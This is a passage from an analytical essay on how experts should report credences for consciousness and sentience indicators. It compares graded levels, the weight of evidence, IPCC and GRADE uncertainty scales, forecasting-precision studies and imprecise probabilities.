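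Shiller and colleagues accept that experts may answer either way. They say in a footnote that credences for graded indicators may reflect how much of the property an expert expects, "perhaps beyond some threshold". But in each run of their model, an indicator is either present or absent. They interpret "present" as present enough to count as evidence, and each expert has to decide how much is enough.

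The invertebrate table has the same problem, even though Rethink Priorities warns readers that its labels don't necessarily show extent. A rater needs some minimum in mind before writing "likely yes" for centralised information processing, and the label doesn't record that minimum.

### Two systems with the same credence

Suppose researchers could score how consistent a system's choices are on an open-ended scale, where 0 is random choice and 1 is the consistency of a typical person. They estimate a score of about 0.55 for system A and 0.75 for system B, but they know much less about B. They describe their uncertainty about each score with a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean, so A's score is probably between 0.45 and 0.65, and B's is probably between 0.25 and 1.25.

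The probability that a system scores above a threshold is

Φ((mean − threshold) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. With a threshold of 0.5, the fraction in brackets is 0.05 / 0.05 for A and 0.25 / 0.25 for B. Both are equal to 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Other thresholds give different results:

| Threshold for "present" | Credence for A | Credence for B |
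|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | Below 0.001 | 0.50 |

Although A and B both have a credence of 0.84, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes A unlikely to have the indicator and lowers the credence for B only slightly. More trials could change B's rating a lot, but they would achieve little for A, because the remaining question there is where the threshold should be. Someone who saw only the credences would miss these differences and treat the systems alike.

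If the experts reported the expected degree instead, they would write 0.55 for A and 0.75 for B. A reader who took these as credences would think the experts had almost no idea about A, the system they know best.

A single number can't avoid this, because any system whose mean is one standard deviation above the threshold gets 0.84. Two numbers are enough, at least for a bell curve. If a rater gives 0.84 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.16 for a threshold of 0.6, the mean must be 0.55, halfway between the thresholds, and the standard deviation 0.05.

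### Absent, low, medium or high

Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that their model loses information by treating graded properties as present or absent. In future work, they may try continuous variables or a few levels, such as absent, low, medium and high. An expert could then divide their credence among the four levels.

To see what this would change, suppose that "low" starts at a score of 0.25, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 0.75. The table shows how the credences for A and B would divide among these levels, and gives invented figures for how common each level is among conscious and non-conscious systems.

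| Level | Credence for A | Credence for B | Share of conscious systems | Share of non-conscious systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.00 | 0.02 | 10% | 40% |
| Low | 0.16 | 0.14 | 20% | 30% |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.34 | 30% | 20% |
| High | 0.00 | 0.50 | 40% | 10% |

The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a medium level and 4 for a high one. With a prior of 1/6, a system that is definitely at the medium level has a 0.23 probability of being conscious, and one that is definitely at the high level has a 0.44 probability. Averaging over the four levels, weighted by the credences, gives 0.21 for A and 0.32 for B. If the calculation used only "present" (medium or high) and "absent" (everything else), both systems would get 0.28. That is too high for A, which almost certainly isn't at the high level, and too low for B, which may well be.

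Levels would also let the modellers set the threshold. Shiller and colleagues note that a very small degree of intelligence might satisfy one version of a stance while another version requires much more, and that they aimed for a middle course. They can't tell from a single credence which version an expert had in mind. With four levels, the modellers could use the same answers for both versions. Under a lenient stance that counted even a low level as present, the credence would be 1.00 for A and 0.98 for B. Under a strict stance that required a high level, it would be 0.00 for A and 0.50 for B.

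The main drawback of separate scales is the number of extra judgements they require. A link between a feature and an indicator currently needs two probabilities, one for finding the indicator when the feature is present and one for finding it when the feature is absent. If both had four levels, the link would need 12, because each level of the feature needs its own set of probabilities for the indicator's four levels, and three of those determine the fourth. Shiller and colleagues say that such relationships are challenging to specify for continuous variables and that using them would take a lot of computation. A simpler version would keep features as present or absent and give levels only to graded indicators, which would need six probabilities per link. Indicators such as being carbon-based could still be rated as present or absent.

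The words "low", "medium" and "high" would also need definitions. Otherwise, one expert would rate as "medium" what another rates as "high", and experts would disagree about three boundaries instead of one threshold. For the chatbot's preferences, "medium" might mean choosing the same activity in 70% to 90% of reworded trials. Boundaries like these are harder to think of for understanding emotions.

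### The evidence behind a credence

Dividing a credence among levels still doesn't show how much evidence there is. An expert who has read many conflicting studies might spread their credence as widely as someone who knows nothing about the system.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from the "weight" of the argument for it, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in his view it always increases the weight. Twenty conflicting studies of a crab could therefore leave the probability at 0.5 but greatly increase the weight.

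Weight has no direction, so a body of evidence has the same weight for the claim that crabs guard their wounds as for the claim that they don't. Weight also differs from the width of a bell curve. Keynes imagined a quantity that could be any whole number from 5 to 9, until new evidence ruled out 6 and 7. The likely error is then larger, even though there is more evidence. System B's wide bell curve could likewise come from a single poor study or from several good ones that point to different scores.

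Keynes illustrated weight with two urns. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and the second contains them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first.

The difference affects how much new evidence changes the probability. Suppose someone draws balls from the second urn, replacing each one, and considers every proportion equally probable at the start. One white ball raises the probability that the next will be white from 0.50 to 0.67, and five in a row raise it to 0.86. If the same person had first drawn 20 white and 20 black balls, the probability would also be 0.50, but one more white ball would raise it only to 0.51, and five in a row only to 0.55. For the first urn, the probability would stay at 0.50 whatever colours came out.

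The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this resistance to change "resilience". James M. Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), used the idea to explain how the weight of evidence affects what a person believes. On his account, more evidence doesn't have to move a credence closer to 0 or 1, but it tends to make it more stable when further data come in. A rater could therefore express weight by saying how far a good new study would move their credence, for example "0.5, and one good experiment could take me to 0.8".

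In testing the Digital Consciousness Model, Shiller and colleagues tried two priors that both started at 0.5 but differed in how resistant they were to change. Under one stance, which links consciousness to processing that loops back on itself, the evidence about language models raised the probability of consciousness with the weaker prior and lowered it with the firmer one. They suspect that uncertainty within the stance had more effect when the prior was weak. This is the only case they mention in which the choice of prior changed the direction of the result, so the prior's firmness may matter little for the other stances.

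Resilience is an imperfect sign of the weight of evidence, however. A credence can be stable because nobody can think of any evidence that would change it. An expert with a credence of 0.5 that a chatbot understands emotions beyond "simple pattern matching" might keep it for years with no good evidence behind it. Resilience also depends on the kind of new evidence. After ten thousand trials of a chatbot's choices, another thousand would hardly change an expert's credence that it has preferences, but a persuasive paper on the nature of preferences might.

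Some philosophers also doubt that relevant evidence always adds weight. Jochen Runde argues that new evidence may reveal that our evidence is more limited than we thought, as Peden reports in *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*. If a rater learned that 15 of the 20 crab studies had used the same faulty equipment, it would be odd to say that this discovery had added weight to the evidence for their credence.

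A bigger difficulty for a table of indicators is that weights often can't be compared. Keynes thought that two arguments could always be compared if they had the same conclusion and one included all the other's evidence plus more. Where the conclusions differ or the evidence doesn't overlap, he thought comparison was often impossible. A rating of crabs has more weight after an extra study, but there may be no answer to whether it has more weight than a rating of chatbots. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that there is no accepted way to formalise weight, and defends one that uses the imprecision of a probability.

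Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical significance, but he later returned to it when writing about long-term expectations in his *General Theory*. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he explained there that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

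The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to keep these judgements separate. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one for the likelihood of an outcome and the other for confidence in a finding.

The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities:

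| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The terms have deliberately fuzzy boundaries. Unlike the labels in the invertebrate table, they include one for an even balance, "about as likely as not", but Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge.

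Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose one, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence should increase with both, but no formula determines the level, and two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. Authors should also explain their reasoning in the text. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the numbers that an earlier version of the guidance attached to these levels, and they warn against interpreting confidence as a probability.

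A single sentence can state degree, probability and confidence separately. For example, an IPCC report stated with medium confidence that the average global surface temperature for 2016–2035 was very unlikely to be more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Here, 1.5 °C is the degree of warming, "very unlikely" is the probability of exceeding it, and "medium confidence" describes the support for that probability. A rating of a sentience indicator could have the same form, such as "likely to choose the same activity in at least 70% of trials (low confidence)".

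The separate rating for agreement would help with the two experts who answered 0.9 and 0.1 about the chatbot's preferences. If both had seen many trials, their average of 0.5 would be labelled as having robust evidence and low agreement. Two experts who answered 0.5 because they knew nothing would have their average labelled as having limited evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to evaluate a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. Similarly, an expert could rate the chatbot's preferences twice, first assuming that a preference is a stable tendency to choose and then assuming that it requires wanting something.

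Most IPCC findings carry only a likelihood or a confidence rating. Authors use likelihood when they can estimate a probability, and they needn't mention confidence if it is high or very high. If they can tell only the direction or rough size of an effect, they give a confidence level without a likelihood. If a variable is ambiguous or the processes behind it are poorly known, they report only the evidence and agreement. Consistent preferences in a chatbot would probably fall into this last group, so an author following the IPCC's rules would not supply the number that the Digital Consciousness Model needs.

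In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. The scientists assigned more confidence when evidence and agreement were higher, as they should, and gave slightly more weight to evidence. For a finding with low evidence and low agreement, the guidance is to report only the evidence and agreement, but just 12% of the scientists declined to assign a confidence level.

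The researchers also showed the scientists combinations such as "likely" with "medium confidence" and asked which range of probabilities each combination meant. They counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell within the official one:

| Combination | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
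| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is strict, since an answer of 60% to 80% for "likely" would fail even though most of it is in the official range. The average answer for "very unlikely" was about 16 percentage points wide, so it couldn't fit into the official range of only ten points. Still, when the confidence level fell from high to medium, the scientists' ranges became wider and moved towards 50%. They were using the confidence level to adjust the likelihood, and so combined two judgements that the IPCC had separated.

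Authors are divided on this as well. Some of those interviewed by Janzwood (2020), as summarised by Kause and colleagues, treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate. Unfamiliarity with the guidance may be part of the problem. About 81% of physical scientists in the survey said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact gap is uncertain. One participant used only the ratings for evidence and agreement, and didn't believe they could be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

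### Effect size and certainty in medicine

Medical researchers have a more regular way of reporting two judgements side by side. When they combine studies of a treatment, they estimate the size of its effect and may then rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, usually with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

*Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, lists five main factors that raters consider: whether the studies are at risk of bias, whether the estimate is precise, whether the studies agree, how directly the evidence answers the question, and whether publication or reporting has favoured some results. Raters judge each outcome separately, so a drug might have high-certainty evidence for reducing pain and low-certainty evidence for preventing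 death. They rate the individual factors first and then make an overall judgement, as the EQUATOR Network's *Certainty assessment* explains.

The EQUATOR Network's *Certainty of evidence* gives an example of the resulting format: a risk ratio of 1.17, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.68, from four studies with 1,781 participants and moderate-certainty evidence. The estimated risk is 17% higher for treated people, though the interval also includes a lower risk. Reviewers can also put the same kinds of information into words, as in "Hip protectors probably reduce the risk of hip fracture slightly", where "probably" expresses the certainty and "slightly" the size of the effect.

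This format would suit much of the invertebrate table. In an invented example, if 28 of 40 injured brown crabs touched their wounds in two experiments, the cell could read "touches wounds in about 70% of cases, low certainty", with a note that both experiments came from the same laboratory. The directness factor would cover the use of evidence from shore crabs in a cell meant for all crabs. The publication bias factor would cover the possibility that experiments in which crabs ignored their wounds were never published. The table could have included the ant mirror study as very-low-certainty evidence instead of leaving it out and entering "unknown".

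GRADE would be harder to apply to the Digital Consciousness Model because raters need a body of studies and something to measure, and some of the AI indicators may have neither. For example, an expert's impression that a chatbot understands emotions has no effect size.

Trained people seem able to use GRADE fairly consistently. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had participants work independently after two training exercises, and concluded that different raters reach similar results. This is more encouraging for a small research team that can train its raters than for a long survey that experts answer by email. Changes in procedure can also matter. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains* (2024) compared judging two GRADE factors together with judging them separately, and found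 only moderate agreement.

### Objections to extra scales

The most practical objection to separate scales is the work they require. Only 6 of the 16 experts on language models rated every indicator in the Digital Consciousness Model's survey, which required just one number per indicator. Dividing a credence among four levels takes three numbers, since the fourth follows from the others. For 206 indicators, that makes 618 numbers, and a rating for weight would bring the total to 824. Medicine has well-established guidance on rating certainty and far more researchers, but Siedler, Tangri and colleagues found that only about a third of 1,023 systematic reviews from leading medical journals over 11 years assessed the certainty of their evidence, although the share was rising.

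The experts could give far fewer than 824 numbers, because some indicators don't come in degrees and don't need levels. Someone on the research team, instead of the experts, could rate the weight of evidence once for each indicator after searching the literature. Rethink Priorities did something close to this when it decided whether the data on an invertebrate were sufficient. The experts would then answer extra questions only where the degree matters.

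A second worry is that the two answers may be so closely related that the second adds little. Raters who expect a property to be present to a high degree will usually be surer that it is present, and those who have seen a lot of evidence will often have credences further from 0.5. GRADE links effect size to certainty by allowing a large effect to raise the certainty of evidence from observational studies.

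A pilot survey of perhaps 20 graded indicators could show, with little effort, how often ratings of degree and confidence differ. Even if the two were highly correlated, a separate confidence rating would still be useful, since the exceptions may be the cases that matter most. System A, with its modest score and high credence, would be one exception. Another would be a credence of 0.5 based on twenty studies, which many readers would otherwise take as a sign that little is known.

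The hardest objection is that it is unclear how to use the extra ratings. The four-level calculation provides a rule for degree of presence, although the likelihoods that go into it are guesswork. There is no agreed rule for weight. Pulling credences with little evidence behind them towards 0.5, as the climate scientists did when they saw "medium confidence", would count the weakness of the evidence twice, because a careful expert will already have allowed for it. For example, someone who has read one weak study reporting that crabs guard wounds might already have written 0.6 instead of 0.9 because the study is weak.

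Weight can still be useful without entering the calculation. If an indicator has a credence of 0.5, the Digital Consciousness Model counts it as present in about half of its runs. That is reasonable for the current estimate, whether the credence is based on no evidence or on twenty studies. Weight helps afterwards, in deciding which indicators to study next and how far to revise a rating when a new result comes in. Keynes saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence, but a team with the budget for one more experiment has an easier choice. It could start with an indicator that bears strongly on sentience but has a credence near 0.5 and hardly any studies behind it.

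## False precision and the information lost in broad categories

A rater who gives crabs a credence of 0.63 for wound guarding appears to distinguish this case from one that deserves 0.58 or 0.68, but hardly anyone can make a distinction that fine after reading a handful of studies. This is the false-precision objection to numeric credences. If the objection is right, the last digit carries no information, but readers may still take it as a sign of careful measurement.

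Intelligence analysts have the same argument about their own estimates. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that numeric probabilities risk "conveying to the policy client a degree of precision that does not exist". He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) treats this as an empirical question. If the finer distinctions carry no information, rounding the numbers shouldn't make them less accurate.

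The Digital Consciousness Model can produce a figure like 0.63 even if no expert claims that much precision. If six experts give an indicator 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.63, although every expert used tenths. The extra digit does no harm in the calculation, but in a published table it could lead readers to mistake six rough guesses for a measurement.

### Precision and calibration

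Precision is how finely a scale divides credences, and calibration is how well the credences match what turns out to be true. A rater who gives 0.97 to many indicators, of which only 70% turn out to be present, is precise but badly calibrated. A rater who gives 0.5 to every indicator in a set is perfectly calibrated if half of them are present, but those ratings don't help distinguish the present indicators from the absent ones.

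Researchers can eventually check many indicators, for example by finding nociceptors in honey bees, but no comparable discovery would settle whether bees are sentient. So it makes sense to ask for calibrated credences about indicators, even though nobody can check the resulting credence in sentience.

A finer scale needs more data to check. Researchers would need about 760 settled ratings at each value to confirm that indicators rated 0.63 are present more often than indicators rated 0.58. With that many, the expected gap of five percentage points would be twice its standard error. The original Digital Consciousness Model has only 824 ratings in total, for 206 indicators and four systems. By the same standard, researchers would need about 22 settled ratings for each label to separate "lean yes" from "likely yes", if the true frequencies were at the labels' midpoints of 62.5% and 87.5%.

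This supports part of the objection, because neither project could ever show that the second decimal place of a particular credence was right. But small differences between credences might improve accuracy on average, and a scoring rule can measure that without a separate check of each value.

### The price of a broad label

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, averaged over many cases. Lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if it is absent, so a credence of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the indicator is present and 0.36 if it is absent. A rater who always writes 0.5 scores 0.25.

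Suppose a rater has a well-calibrated credence *p* but reports a different number *q*. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A rater with credence *p* has an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) even if they report *p* exactly, because they don't know the answer. Reporting *q* instead adds (*p* − *q*)². Each credence bucket in the invertebrate table is 0.25 wide, so replacing a credence with the midpoint of its bucket changes it by at most 0.125 and adds at most 0.125², or about 0.0156, to the expected penalty. If credences are spread evenly across the bucket, the average addition is only about 0.005.

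Broad categories can even help an overconfident rater. Suppose a rater writes 0.98 for indicators that are present 85% of the time. The excess confidence adds 0.0169 to the expected score. Replacing 0.98 with 0.875, the midpoint of "likely yes", reduces the added amount to 0.0006.

Measured by the Brier score, the labels lose very little accuracy. The loss looks much larger in odds. "Likely yes" covers both 0.76, with odds of about 3 to 1, and 0.999, with odds of 999 to 1. The category's midpoint, 0.875, has odds of 7 to 1, about twice the first figure but less than a hundredth of the second. Yet using the midpoint adds nearly the same amount to the expected Brier score in both cases, 0.013 for a credence of 0.76 and 0.015 for a credence of 0.999.

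Buckets of equal width in probability are coarsest at the extremes when measured in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Near 1, the chance of being wrong is tiny, so a small change in credence changes the odds by a large factor. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the odds by about 4%, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles them. "Lean yes" runs from even odds to 3 to 1, but "likely yes" covers everything from 3 to 1 up. "Likely no" is just as broad in the other direction.

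Whether the information lost in a broad category matters depends on how the rating is used. The Digital Consciousness Model treats a credence as the share of runs in which the indicator is present, so the error in the result is proportional to the error in the credence. For example, if an indicator's presence makes the probability of consciousness 0.375 and its absence makes it 0.09, a credence of 0.76 gives an average of 0.31 and a credence of 0.999 gives 0.37. Replacing either credence with the midpoint of the two gives 0.34. The error is modest for one indicator, but errors can accumulate over many.

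Odds matter more to someone deciding whether a question is settled. A team would probably want another experiment at 0.76 but not at 0.999, and "likely yes" covers both. Splitting the outer buckets at 10% and 90% would help. That would make six labels, and the most confident "yes" would start at odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

### Rounding geopolitical forecasts

These calculations assume that raters are well calibrated, but people often aren't. Friedman and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on actual forecasts, using data from the Good Judgment Project. The project recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. Participants gave probabilities for events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The project randomly assigned some to work in teams and some to receive an hour of training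 in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the best 2% "superforecasters".

The study covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. Friedman and colleagues scored the forecasts, then replaced each one with the midpoint of the broad bin it fell into and scored them again. They used two bins to imitate phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three bins corresponded to low, moderate and high confidence. For seven bins, they tried both equal widths and the official 2015 US intelligence scale, which has narrower bins at the ends.

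They then calculated how much the Brier score for each question got worse. Treating the question as the unit left them with only 380 observations, but it avoided counting related forecasts as independent evidence. The median increases were:

| Forecasters | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 equal bins | 7 official bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
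| Trained, working in teams | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

Rounding to two or three bins made every group less accurate, so these people could make finer distinctions than Lowenthal's argument suggests. Rounding to seven bins reduced accuracy very little for most of them. Using the invertebrate table's four labels would probably reduce accuracy less than using three bins but more than using seven.

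The percentages for superforecasters look large partly because their original scores were so good. If someone gives a 5% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 25 times as high but only 0.06 worse.

The two seven-bin columns show the value of narrow bins at the ends. The official scale, which has them, cut the median loss for superforecasters from 10.2% to 1.7%. This fits the argument from odds that a scale with only a few labels should use more of them for credences near 0 and 1. Friedman also told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy from precision were especially large for very rare events.

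But the extra precision didn't always help ordinary forecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in the two outermost of the seven equal bins, the median Brier score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, and the median logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, improved by 7.5%. The same rounding made the median Brier score for superforecasters 32.2% worse. Distinguishing 0.95 from 0.99 can therefore be valuable, but only when the forecaster can do so reliably.

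The study by Friedman and colleagues gives little support for using a figure as precise as 0.63. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, and nearly half were multiples of 10%. The study also estimated how many bins each person could use before extra bins stopped making a statistically detectable difference. That number was no higher for people who departed from multiples of 10% more often, so giving more precise numbers wasn't a sign that someone could judge probabilities more finely.

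The average superforecaster could use about 11 bins. One of the study's regressions implies only about 3.6 for someone of average accuracy outside that group. This is probably an underestimate, because small losses are hard to detect in one person's forecasts. Still, four labels may be close to the most that an ordinary rater working alone can use. The results for whole groups are a better guide to the Digital Consciousness Model, which averages several experts. They support using something like tenths rather than very broad categories, but they don't show that hundredths add anything.

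Training increased the number of usable bins by about 0.7, and teamwork increased it by about 0.4. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference. Shiller and colleagues could therefore try a short training session before the next survey, and there is no obvious reason to restrict the survey to mathematically inclined experts.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to sentience indicators. IARPA required questions whose outcomes everyone could judge afterwards, and participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so they could learn from their mistakes. Someone who rates nociceptors in bees may wait decades for an answer. However, Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the present to be easier than forecasts, because a forecaster also has to allow for what might change, though they had no data to test this.

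The results probably apply best to indicators that an experiment could settle. They apply poorly to a chatbot's consistent preferences, because no agreed outcome could show whether 0.6 was more accurate than 0.7.

The study also had all its participants forecast in numbers, not words, and the researchers rounded those numbers later. People choosing between "lean yes" and "likely yes" might think less carefully than people choosing a percentage. If so, the study underestimates how much information is lost by using labels.

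### Fewer labels for diagnostic strength

The closest test on sentience itself comes from Shiller and colleagues, who merged their nine labels for diagnostic strength into five. The direction of the evidence stayed the same, but large updates shrank. They take the unchanged direction as evidence that their results don't depend on overly precise categories. If the results had matched completely, they would have concluded that nine labels were needlessly specific.

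Each merger kept the weaker of two labels, which also lowered the likelihood ratios. Overwhelming support for an overwhelmingly demanding feature has a likelihood ratio of about 45 when the feature is present. After the merger, both labels become "strong" and the ratio falls to 6.7. For moderate support and a moderately demanding feature, the ratio falls from 2.4 to about 1.2.

Even a few such changes can have a large effect. If a system has three independent features of the moderate kind and the prior is 1/6, the features raise the probability of consciousness to 0.73 under the original labels, but only to about 0.28 after the merger. This difference is about as large as the fall for humans under global workspace theory, so the lower ratios alone could explain much of that fall.

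Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding to midpoints, which moves some forecasts up and others down. A similar test of the Digital Consciousness Model could give each merged pair of labels an intermediate ratio. "Weak" (1.5) and "moderate" (3) could share a ratio of about 2.1, and "strong" (8) and "overwhelming" (50) could share a ratio of 20. If large updates still shrank, the smaller number of labels would be a more likely cause.

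Neither version would test the experts' credences, because the modellers chose the strength labels themselves. To test them, someone could replace each of the 206 mean credences with the midpoint of its bucket in the invertebrate table and run the model again. This would show whether the experts' extra precision affects the conclusion, and it would take fairly little work because the code is public.

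### How readers interpret probability words

Researchers who run rounding experiments assume that the reader knows which range a label stands for. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that the report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

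Readers often don't apply printed definitions that should prevent such misunderstandings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested 223 volunteers on sentences from an IPCC climate report. Participants estimated the probabilities that "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and another could open the official table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. One saw the official ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

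When the text didn't include ranges, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official definitions, compared with 41% when it did. Access to the table alone helped only slightly. The errors were mostly toward 50%. "Very unlikely" officially meant less than 10%, but the median estimate was 33% without ranges in the text and 17% with them. A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, although the official definition was more than 90%.

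A later study extended this to 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the public interpreted the statements as less extreme than intended in every sample, and that printing the range beside the word helped. But only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions even when they saw the figures, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu suggested to them that some readers couldn't entirely suppress their own views about the climate.

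Readers of the invertebrate table may have the same difficulty. Someone who already believes that crabs feel pain could read "lean yes" for protective behavior as 80%, while a sceptic could read it as 55%, and both would think they were reporting the table's rating. The table defines its labels only once, in the introduction, so it is closer to the lookup table than to the more successful format, which gives a range in every sentence. Writing "lean yes (50–75%)" in each cell would be an easy improvement.

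Organisations also use the same word for different ranges. In the invertebrate table, "likely yes" starts at 75%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares scales on which "likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60% to 90% for NATO. A credence of 70% is therefore "likely" on all three scales but only "lean yes" in the invertebrate table. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that research on verbal expressions consistently criticises using them without numbers.

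Another remedy is to choose ranges that match ordinary usage. Budescu and his collaborators asked people what the IPCC's words meant to them in daily life and derived new ranges from an American sample's answers. They then applied these ranges to the estimates that Australian and British participants had given for the IPCC sentences. About 40% of the estimates matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

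According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people are fairly consistent in how they use words for uncertainty but differ from one another, although some studies dispute even the individual consistency. If one person filled in a whole row of the invertebrate table, the labels in that row might therefore be comparable even if readers misjudged what each one meant, but this is less certain if several people filled it in.

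In the 2009 experiment, participants also gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a vague event ("the most extreme" hot and cold nights) than when it described a precise rise in sea level. The two sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not have been the cause. But Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. Otherwise, readers could agree that "lean yes" means 50% to 75% and still disagree about what is being rated.

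### Intervals and imprecise credences

Budescu and colleagues also recommend that the width of a printed range match the quality of the evidence. One statement might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". Participants who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. An investigator of sentience could also record an interval without a label or a single number.

An interval could show how much evidence a rating is based on. A rater who has read twenty conflicting studies of crabs and one who has found no studies might both write 0.5 if asked for a single number. If asked for an interval, the first might write 0.45 to 0.55 and the second 0.1 to 0.9.

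The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that some evidence is too vague to justify a precise credence. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. If every proportion is treated as equally probable, the probability of drawing 17 white balls in 100 draws with replacement is exactly 1/101. It seems odd for someone who knows nothing about the proportions to have such a specific opinion.

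Joyce represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments, which he compares to a committee. Each member has precise credences, but the person definitely believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences for an indicator run from 0.1 to 0.9, the person has an imprecise credence covering that interval.

A rater with a precise credence of 0.6 can write "lean yes" as a rough report of it, but a rater with an imprecise credence of 0.5 to 0.75 has no precise credence to report. Friedman and colleagues, by contrast, treat a range of probabilities as equivalent to its midpoint when every value in it is equally likely. An interval of 0.1 to 0.9 would then give the same guidance for a single decision as a credence of 0.5.

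Intervals don't entirely avoid false precision, because a rater has to choose two endpoints. If 0.63 is too exact, an interval from 0.42 to 0.71 may be worse, since it requires two exact numbers. A very wide interval can also prevent learning. Suppose the committee for the urn includes members with every possible opinion, held with every possible degree of stubbornness. After five white balls in a row, some members will still have a credence close to 0 that the next ball is white, and others will have one close to 1, so the interval won't have narrowed. To learn anything, the person has to exclude some opinions at the start, and the evidence doesn't determine which ones.

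Adam Elga, also a philosopher, objects that imprecise credences permit bad sequences of choices. Suppose researchers are about to test whether crabs guard their wounds, and someone offers a rater two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the crabs guard their wounds and wins $15 if they don't. Bet B wins $15 if they do and loses $10 if they don't. A rater who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

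A rater with a precise credence *p* expects to gain 15 − 25*p* dollars from bet A and 25*p* − 10 dollars from bet B. Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6, and bet B if *p* is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. If the rater instead has an imprecise credence of 0.3 to 0.7, the expected gain from each bet runs from −$2.50 to $7.50, depending on which credence in that range is used. Many rules for imprecise credences would allow the rater to refuse both bets and so miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

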